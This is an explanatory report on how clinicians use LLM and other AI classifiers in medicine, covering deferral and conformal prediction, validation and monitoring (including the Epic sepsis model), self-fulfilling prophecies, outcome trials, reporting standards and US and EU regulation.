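Explanations have done little to protect clinicians from wrong predictions. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, biased predictions lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with an image-based explanation and by 11.3 points without one. The interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so explanations could have raised accuracy somewhat or lowered it slightly. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the model's prediction and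 to 88.5% with an added explanation, but chance could explain the further gain. An LLM's written explanation might have a different effect because it is an argument, not a highlighted image.

The effect of showing a probability is less clear. None of the three studies (Jabbour and colleagues, Chanda and colleagues, and the trial with planted errors) compared the same advice with and without one. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a conference presentation by Pranav Rajpurkar that offers indirect evidence, from a study of 227 radiologists. AI advice worked best when the radiologist was uncertain and the model was confident, while uncertain advice made the radiologists' performance worse. A probability might therefore help if it led doctors to ignore uncertain advice. It could also make wrong answers more convincing, since LLMs often state high probabilities for those too.

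### Overruling the model in time

Time pressure can make a wrong suggestion more harmful. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) analysed 560 estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, all made with AI advice. In 67 cases, the advice led experts to move their estimate across a 25% threshold, which corrected 29 wrong judgements and made 38 right ones wrong. About 7% of estimates went from right to wrong with or without time pressure, but under pressure these estimates ended up further from the truth. There were too few cases for a formal statistical test.

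Most trials with LLMs have given doctors plenty of time. Everett and colleagues' physicians spent 10 to 12 minutes on each written case, and those in the trial with planted errors had 75 minutes for six cases. Some emergency patients need treatment sooner. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks, not from advice given while the doctor is still questioning the patient. There is therefore less evidence about whether doctors overrule a model in time than about whether they notice its errors.

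### The cost of ignoring good advice

A doctor who overrules the model too often also harms patients. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an early trial, from 2024, of 50 physicians. The median score was 76% with an LLM and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

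Later trials have mostly been more favourable. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 physicians in Pakistan who had learned to use LLMs. Those with access to an LLM scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who had access to it. According to the wider evidence summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians with an LLM do better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis, but the size of the effect varies and many studies have a risk of bias.

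Chanda and colleagues' counts show that physicians lost accuracy by resisting good advice. The model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so a physician who copied every answer would have scored 87.5%. Physicians using their own judgement scored 82.6%. They accepted 17 wrong answers that they should have rejected, and they rejected 61 right answers that would have corrected their own mistakes.

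Copying every answer the model gives would still be a poor rule for patient care. In a written case, someone has already examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts, which is much of a doctor's work. The model's errors may also be concentrated in the most dangerous cases, which an average score does not show.

The 227 radiologists had a similar problem. The image model had a higher AUROC than 78% of them, but giving them its output did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. Rajpurkar proposed dividing the work instead, so that the model reads the cases on which it is confident and clinicians read the rest, seeing its output only when they are unsure.

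### Coverage and errors among the cases the model keeps

Leaving a case to a clinician because the model's output is too uncertain is called deferral. Two numbers describe how well it works:

coverage = cases the model keeps / all cases

error among retained cases = wrong answers among the cases it keeps / cases it keeps

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 patients and is wrong about 100 of them. The hospital defers the 200 cases with the lowest answer confidence, so coverage is 80%. The benefit depends on how many of the 100 errors are among those 200.

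| How well confidence identifies errors | Errors in the 200 deferred cases | Errors in the 800 retained cases | Error among retained cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 20 | 80 | 10% |
| Fairly well | 60 | 40 | 5% |
| Perfectly | 100 | 0 | 0% |

If a model's confidence is uninformative, clinicians review 200 cases and the other 800 are as unreliable as before. The studies of answer confidence described earlier found that LLMs differ widely in how informative their confidence is.

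Deferral reduces total errors only if clinicians make fewer errors on the deferred cases than the model would have. In the middle row, the model would have misclassified 60 of the 200 deferred cases, or 30%. If clinicians misclassify 20% of them, the total falls from 100 errors to 80. If the cases are so hard that clinicians misclassify 40%, the total rises to 120.

Using answer confidence to choose which patients to defer to clinicians can also select the wrong ones. Suppose a hospital acts when the risk of death is at least 10%. A patient with a predicted risk of 11% will probably survive, so the model can be 89% confident in the answer "will survive". Yet a small error in the predicted risk could reverse the hospital's decision. It makes more sense to defer patients whose risk is near the hospital's decision threshold than those whose risk is near 50%.

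### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces the model's single answer with a set of possible classes. It guarantees how often, on average, the set contains the true one. For a 90% guarantee, it works as follows:

1. Take calibration patients whose outcomes are known and whom developers did not use to train the model.
2. For each of them, record the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
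3. Rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of patients. With 99 patients, this is the 90th. It becomes the cut-off.
4. For each new patient, list every class whose probability is at or above the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.30. A patient with a 15% predicted risk of death gets the set "survive", because "die" falls below the cut-off. A patient with a 40% risk gets a set containing both classes, so the hospital can defer that case to a clinician.

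The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but it requires new patients to resemble the calibration patients, as if they all came from one pool in random order. As with recalibration, a different hospital, a new treatment or an updated model can break this assumption.

Researchers use "coverage" for both the share of cases that the model keeps and the share of sets that contain the true class. In the rest of this explanation, "set coverage" means the second.

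Prediction sets can reach 90% coverage overall and still perform very poorly for the patients who matter most. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die. The sets contain the true outcome for 860 of the 900 survivors (96%) but for only 40 of the 100 who die (40%). The other 60 who die have a set that contains only "survive". Overall coverage is still 900 of 1,000, the promised 90%.

The error rate among retained cases can also be higher than 10%. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 patients get both classes and the hospital defers them. A set with both classes always contains the truth, so all 100 errors are among the 700 patients with a single class. The model therefore misclassifies about 14% of the patients it keeps, and 60 of the 100 errors are missed deaths.

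Overall set coverage also falls if deaths become more common. If 30% of patients die instead of 10%, and set coverage stays at 40% for those who die and 96% for survivors, overall coverage drops to 79%.

A hospital can correct much of this by calculating a separate cut-off for each class, using only calibration patients who died to set the cut-off for "die". The 90% guarantee would then hold for patients who die as well as for survivors. More survivors would get both classes, so clinicians would have more cases to review. The method also needs at least nine deaths among the calibration patients for a 90% guarantee, and with so few, a particular hospital's set coverage could still be far below 90%.

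### Deferral tested on orthopaedic notes

In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) tested deferral on 5,000 hospital notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi. The task was to sort each note into one of six categories, such as spinal or hip problems. They used a smaller language model that they had trained on labelled notes, because three open LLMs without such training did much worse.

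Software deferred a note if any of three conditions applied:

- The model's confidence was below 0.60.
- The symptoms in the note did not support the category, according to a list that physicians had reviewed.
- The text had language problems, such as an unexpected mixture of scripts.

| | Notes | Model's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 5,000 | 1,425 | 28.5% |
| Retained by the model | 3,615 | 564 | 15.6% |
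| Deferred to clinicians | 1,385 | 861 | 62% |

Deferring the same number of notes at random would have caught about 395 errors, so the rules were clearly informative. Using confidence alone, the model kept 75% of notes and classified 80.2% of them correctly. With all three conditions, it kept 72.3% and classified 84.4% of them correctly. Nearly one in six of these retained notes still had the wrong category, and no clinician would have reviewed them.

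The model's average accuracy was 87.9% on the test data but 71.5% on the 5,000 notes that Ali and colleagues describe as a random sample of that data. The gap is unexplained. In a random sample of this size, chance would shift accuracy by about half a percentage point, so something else must differ. If 87.9% is the right figure for ordinary notes, the model was more accurate on those notes without deferral than on the sample with deferral. The study analysed existing records and no clinician reviewed the deferred notes, so it does not show how many of the 861 errors clinicians would have corrected.

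Chanda and colleagues' system had another signal that could be used for deferral. Before answering, it checked whether the documents it had found were sufficient, and it could search up to three times. The documents passed this check for only 2,207 of 4,855 exam questions (45%) and 437 of 998 questions based on recent case reports (44%). The researchers scored the models only on those questions and drew the physicians' questions from the same group. The gain in the physicians' accuracy therefore applies to a system that would have left more than half of the questions unanswered.

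### When clinicians receive only the hard cases

A model that defers hard cases to clinicians saves them less time than the share of cases it keeps would suggest. Suppose an easy case takes a clinician two minutes and a hard one eight. If the model keeps 800 easy cases and defers 200 hard ones, the clinicians' work falls from 3,200 minutes to 1,600. They see a fifth of the cases, all of them hard, and still do half the original work.

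The model's suggestion is also least useful on these cases. In the orthopaedic data, it was wrong on about 62% of the deferred notes. Since uncertain advice worsened radiologists' performance, a hospital should probably hide the suggestion, at least until the clinician has recorded an opinion.

Clinicians who rarely see ordinary cases may also become worse at recognising unusual ones. This could affect trainees most, because they learn what is normal from routine patients. A hospital can reduce the problem by mixing a random sample of retained cases, unmarked, into the clinicians' work. A 5% sample of the 3,615 retained orthopaedic notes would be about 180 notes, with around 28 errors. Reviewing them would also let the hospital estimate the model's error rate on cases that clinicians don't otherwise check.

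## Evidence required before and after deployment

Most results so far come from stored records, exam questions or written cases. A hospital needs evidence from several further steps before it lets an LLM classifier influence treatment. Each step can reveal a fault that the earlier ones miss, but none alone proves that a model is safe.

| Step | What happens | What a bad result refutes |
|---|---|---|
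| Test on held-out patients | The model classifies patients whom nobody used to build it | That the model works even on familiar kinds of patients |
| External and later-period validation | Researchers repeat the test at other hospitals and on newer patients | That the result holds in other places and at other times |
| Silent running | The model reads live records, but staff do not see its output | That the model works with the data available at that moment |
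| Trial with patient outcomes | Randomly chosen staff or wards see the output | That using the model helps patients |
| Monitoring | The hospital keeps comparing predictions, treatment and outcomes | That the earlier results still hold |

### From stored records to live ones

A test on held-out patients is fair only if nobody used those patients to improve the LLM system, including by choosing its prompt. Suppose researchers try 20 prompts that each have a true AUROC of 0.80, and the measured values vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest measured AUROC will typically be about 0.84. Researchers can avoid this overestimate by choosing the prompt on one group of patients and testing it on another.

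Results can differ considerably on external validation. The appendicitis system described earlier, for example, ranked patients much less well at a second hospital. Validation on later patients tests whether a result holds after treatment and record-keeping change. If those patients fell ill after an LLM's training data ended, the records of their illness also can't have been in that data.

Silent running, also called shadow deployment, tests the model on records as they arrive. A blood sample taken at 9 a.m. may not produce a result until 11, and a doctor may write the morning's note in the evening. A stored record may not show either delay. The hospital also learns how often the model gives an unusable answer and how many alerts staff would receive.

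*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system for early sepsis prediction* (Shashikumar et al., 2025) describes a system that uses an LLM when a conventional sepsis model is uncertain about a patient. The LLM searches the patient's notes for other conditions that could explain the symptoms. On 2,500 stored hospital encounters, the system had a sensitivity of 72.1% and a positive predictive value of 52.9%, and a prospective test gave similar results. The similar prospective results make it unlikely that the first result depended on information that would be missing in practice, but they do not show that using the system would improve patients' outcomes.

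Silent running is also the last chance to compare predictions with outcomes that the model has not influenced.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of hospitals adopting a prediction model before independent testing is the first sepsis model from Epic Systems, an electronic health records supplier. Epic released the model, which is conventional rather than LLM-based, in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals came to use it. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

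In 2021, Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, based on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, they found:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
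| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 183 of its correct alerts were for patients who had not received timely antibiotics, so doctors had little to gain from the other correct alerts.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs at other hospitals ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's figures may differ from later ones partly because the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so the score could rise after a doctor had already suspected an infection.

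Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals can adapt it using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems.

| Range across the four systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
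|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value when the model catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 was better at every site, but a hospital could not copy another's score threshold. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, even though each site had adapted the model.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and they excluded patients who already met the sepsis criteria by then. In Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there (0.60 × 0.70).

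In the positive predictive values, an alert counts as correct if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay, but doctors responding to an alert need to know about the next few hours. In Michigan, only one in 69 scores above the threshold preceded sepsis within four hours, compared with one in 24 at Emory. Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for the same patient, but they may then miss a real deterioration.

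Another problem with the comparison is that version 2 was sending live alerts during the study, while version 1 ran silently. The study's definition of sepsis required signs of organ failure together with a culture order and antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organ failure had another cause. The study would then count the patient as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four sites, so this effect probably explains little of version 2's lead. The study did not test whether either version improved treatment or saved lives.

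A model can stay in use for years after bad results. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used version 1, according to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues. Another 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used version 2.

### When a prediction causes the outcome

Using a model can change patients' outcomes as well as their labels. Suppose a hospital gives intensive treatment to 200 seriously ill patients. Of the 100 with less severe findings, 20 die. Of the 100 with more severe findings, 40 die, but 80 would die without treatment. The hospital then adopts a model that predicts a 20% risk of death for the first group and an 80% risk for the second. Doctors conclude that treatment is futile at an 80% risk and stop treating the second group.

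| | Before: everyone gets treatment | After: high-risk patients get none |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Deaths among 100 patients with a predicted risk of 80% | 40 | 80 |
| All deaths | 60 | 100 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Observed deaths / expected deaths | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.20 | 0 |

Using the model causes 40 deaths, yet every statistic about its predictions improves. AUROC rises because the two groups' death rates move further apart. Calibration becomes perfect because withholding treatment raises the death rate to the predicted 80%. A hospital that looked only at the right-hand column would conclude that the model was excellent.

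*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a more realistic example. A cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects, so it treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the centre doesn't give them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients would have benefited most. Without it they die even sooner, which raises the model's AUROC.

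In the invented case, a test before deployment would have revealed the miscalibration, since the model predicted an 80% risk of death for patients of whom 40% died. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with two kinds of patients and a fixed earlier treatment policy, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have changed any group's outcome. If a model causes harm in this setting and is perfectly calibrated after deployment, it must therefore have been miscalibrated before. An LLM without local recalibration could easily be miscalibrated before deployment, because several of the models discussed earlier greatly overestimated the risk of death.

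Good calibration before deployment does not prevent the harm either. Suppose the model correctly predicts a 40% risk of death for the second group, and doctors withhold treatment at that level. Then 80% of the group die, and monitoring shows that the model underestimates risk. If the hospital recalibrates the model on its latest patients, the prediction rises to 80% and the discrepancy disappears. The new prediction is accurate only for untreated patients, and it makes treatment look even more futile.

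A model's AUROC can also fall because the model helps patients. Suppose 10 of 100 low-risk patients and 40 of 100 high-risk patients die without a preventive drug. A model identifies the high-risk group, doctors give them the drug, and deaths in that group fall to 10. Using the model has saved 30 lives, but its AUROC has dropped from 0.70 to 0.50 because the two groups now have the same death rate. A hospital that withdrew models whenever their AUROC fell would withdraw this one and keep the one that caused 40 deaths.

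Van Amsterdam and colleagues give rules for distinguishing the two situations based on the change in AUROC, the earlier treatment policy and how doctors use the prediction. The rules assume that before deployment either everyone or nobody got the treatment, which is rarely true in a hospital, and the researchers recommend them only for judging past deployments. The researchers also call a model that stays calibrated "useless" for treatment decisions, which is overstated. If a model leads doctors to stop a treatment that doesn't affect survival, the death rate stays the same and the model stays calibrated, but patients avoid the side effects.

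### Trials that measure what happens to patients

The harm in these examples can be seen only by comparing the patients with similar patients whose doctors did not use the model. A before-and-after comparison is weak evidence, because a new ward, a milder winter or a better drug can change the death rate at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares average outcomes. In the first example, the death rates would be 50% with the model and 30% without it. Randomising wards or doctors works better than randomising patients, because a doctor who sees the model's output for one patient may treat the next one differently too.

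Such a large harm would show up quickly, with about 90 patients in each group before allowing for clustering. Realistic benefits are much smaller. To detect a fall in deaths from 10% to 9% with the usual 80% chance of success, a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group. Patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so a cluster trial needs more of them:

multiplier = 1 + (patients per ward − 1) × correlation within wards

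With 200 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is about 3, so each group needs about 40,000 patients. Smaller trials can measure intermediate results, such as time to antibiotics, but faster treatment does not guarantee fewer deaths.

*FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States were linked to a registered prospective trial. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, complications or readmission.

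*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports the largest randomised study of an LLM classifier in ordinary care. OpenAI conducted the study with Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The LLM checked clinicians' entries during each visit and labelled them green, yellow or red according to the severity of any problems it detected. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in relative terms.

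This is better evidence than any benchmark, because the labels reached clinicians while they could still change their decisions. But the groups did not differ significantly in whether patients reported feeling better. The reviewing physicians also worked from the written record, so some of the tool's advantage could have come from prompting clinicians to write more complete notes. OpenAI supplied the underlying model and had an interest in the result. The study tested a tool that comments on a clinician's work in primary care, so it provides little evidence about an LLM that estimates the risk of death in a hospital.

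### Monitoring after deployment

Hospitals can track calibration by comparing each month's events with the number the model predicted. Suppose the predicted risks add up to 50 deaths a month. Chance typically moves the observed number by about 7, the square root of 50. If the true rate falls to 40 a month, one month's result will look like ordinary variation. After six months the shortfall is about 60 deaths, while chance would typically produce a difference of about 17, so the hospital can be fairly sure something has changed. A chart that adds up the monthly differences makes slow drifts easier to see.

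Outcomes take time to arrive, but other warning signs are available the same day, including changes in the average predicted risk, the share of patients above the threshold, the share of unusable answers and the length of the notes. If the share of flagged patients jumps from 17% to 25% overnight, a new note template or model version is a more likely explanation than a sudden increase in sicker patients.

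Rerunning the fixed set of test patients described in the section on stability can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a hospital reruns 200 stored cases every week, and about 6 normally change class. If 20 change one week, chance is very unlikely to be the cause. The records are the same, so the model or the software around it must have changed. To trace the cause, the hospital needs a log of the model version, prompt, settings and output for every prediction.

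Where possible, the hospital should run a new version silently alongside the old one before switching. If the supplier withdraws the old version without notice, the hospital needs a fallback, such as a supervised baseline or its usual procedure without a model.

None of these checks would detect the harmful model in the invented example, because its predictions became more accurate after deployment. The hospital would also have to monitor treatment, where the problem would be obvious within days, since the share of high-risk patients receiving intensive treatment fell from 100% to zero. A hospital can also leave the model switched off on a few randomly chosen wards to keep a comparison group, though this becomes harder to justify once there is good evidence that the model helps.

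Responsibility for this work is often unclear. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that suppliers are responsible for keeping their products working well but do not always do so. A supplier can rerun benchmarks and announce new versions, but only the hospital has records of its patients' treatments and outcomes.

### What reporting standards ask for

Readers can judge a published result only if the study reports enough detail. Three reporting standards from 2024 and 2025 cover most of the details that matter for LLM classifiers.

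Under TRIPOD+AI, the guideline for prediction models, researchers should report calibration as well as discrimination, and performance in important patient groups. TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant and colleagues published in 2025, adds requirements specific to language models. Researchers should also report the model's name and version, the date its training data end, the prompts and how they developed them, and settings such as temperature. The researchers in the brain-haemorrhage study could not fully comply because they did not know the exact version of GPT-5.3.

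PROBAST+AI, by Moons and colleagues (2025), is a tool for judging whether a study's results are likely to be biased. Its questions cover the patients, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. One is whether every input would have been available when the model made its prediction. The study that deliberately predicted death from discharge codes would fail that question. A paper can report everything TRIPOD-LLM requires and still fail PROBAST+AI, because a biased test is still biased when it is fully described.

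Little of the published evidence could support a decision to use an LLM's probabilities in care. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) reviewed 519 studies, of which only 5% used data from real patient care and only 1.2% measured calibration or uncertainty. These figures do not measure compliance with TRIPOD-LLM, because most of the studies appeared before the guideline and many did not predict anything about a patient.

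### US rules

In the United States, software that supports clinical decisions is a medical device unless it meets four legal criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains them in guidance that it revised in January 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. To stay outside device regulation, the software must:

- not analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as continuous heart-rate readings
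- work with medical information, such as test results or discharge summaries
- support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it
- let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation.

The law therefore does not require clinicians to be able to review every AI recommendation. If they can't review them, the software is a device and comes under FDA oversight. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criteria in other ways.

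Time pressure can determine whether the FDA regulates software as a device. The FDA does not think a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation during a critical, time-sensitive decision, partly because urgency increases automation bias. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant to help doctors and patients plan. But software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care, remains a regulated device, as does software that raises an alarm for sepsis. An LLM that sorts emergency patients by urgency would probably also be a device, since staff have to act on its answer within minutes.

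For less urgent uses, the FDA recommends telling clinicians what data the software needs, how developers built and tested it, and which of the patient's data are missing. In one example, software fails the criterion that clinicians be able to review the basis for its recommendation, partly because they aren't told which key variables it used. An LLM can always list key variables, but the list may not reflect what actually influenced its recommendation, so a developer could appear to meet this requirement without giving clinicians a real basis for review.

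According to MedTech Dive, by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, the category that includes LLMs. In August the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which changes no rules. The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, counted more than 500 comments.

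*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises proposals for developers to test a device first on benchmarks and then confirm the results by methods such as shadow deployment or prospective studies. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including repeated benchmarks and clinicians' reviews of sampled cases. This would be risky if monitoring covered only the accuracy of predictions, because a model with self-fulfilling predictions would pass.

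### EU rules

The European Union regulates medical AI under two laws. The Medical Device Regulation already applies to software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and it generally requires an independent body to assess the software before sale. The AI Act classifies AI in a medical device that needs this assessment as high-risk, which adds duties including logging, human oversight, and standards for accuracy and robustness.

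These additional duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for some systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin, a law firm, reports. The European Parliament gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

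The AI Act's list of stand-alone systems includes emergency patient triage, so an LLM used for triage may face the earlier date.

The EU could still reduce the AI Act's requirements for medical devices before 2028. The amending law allows the European Commission to limit the Act's requirements where product laws, including those on medical devices, already contain similar ones, according to the CADE Project. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.
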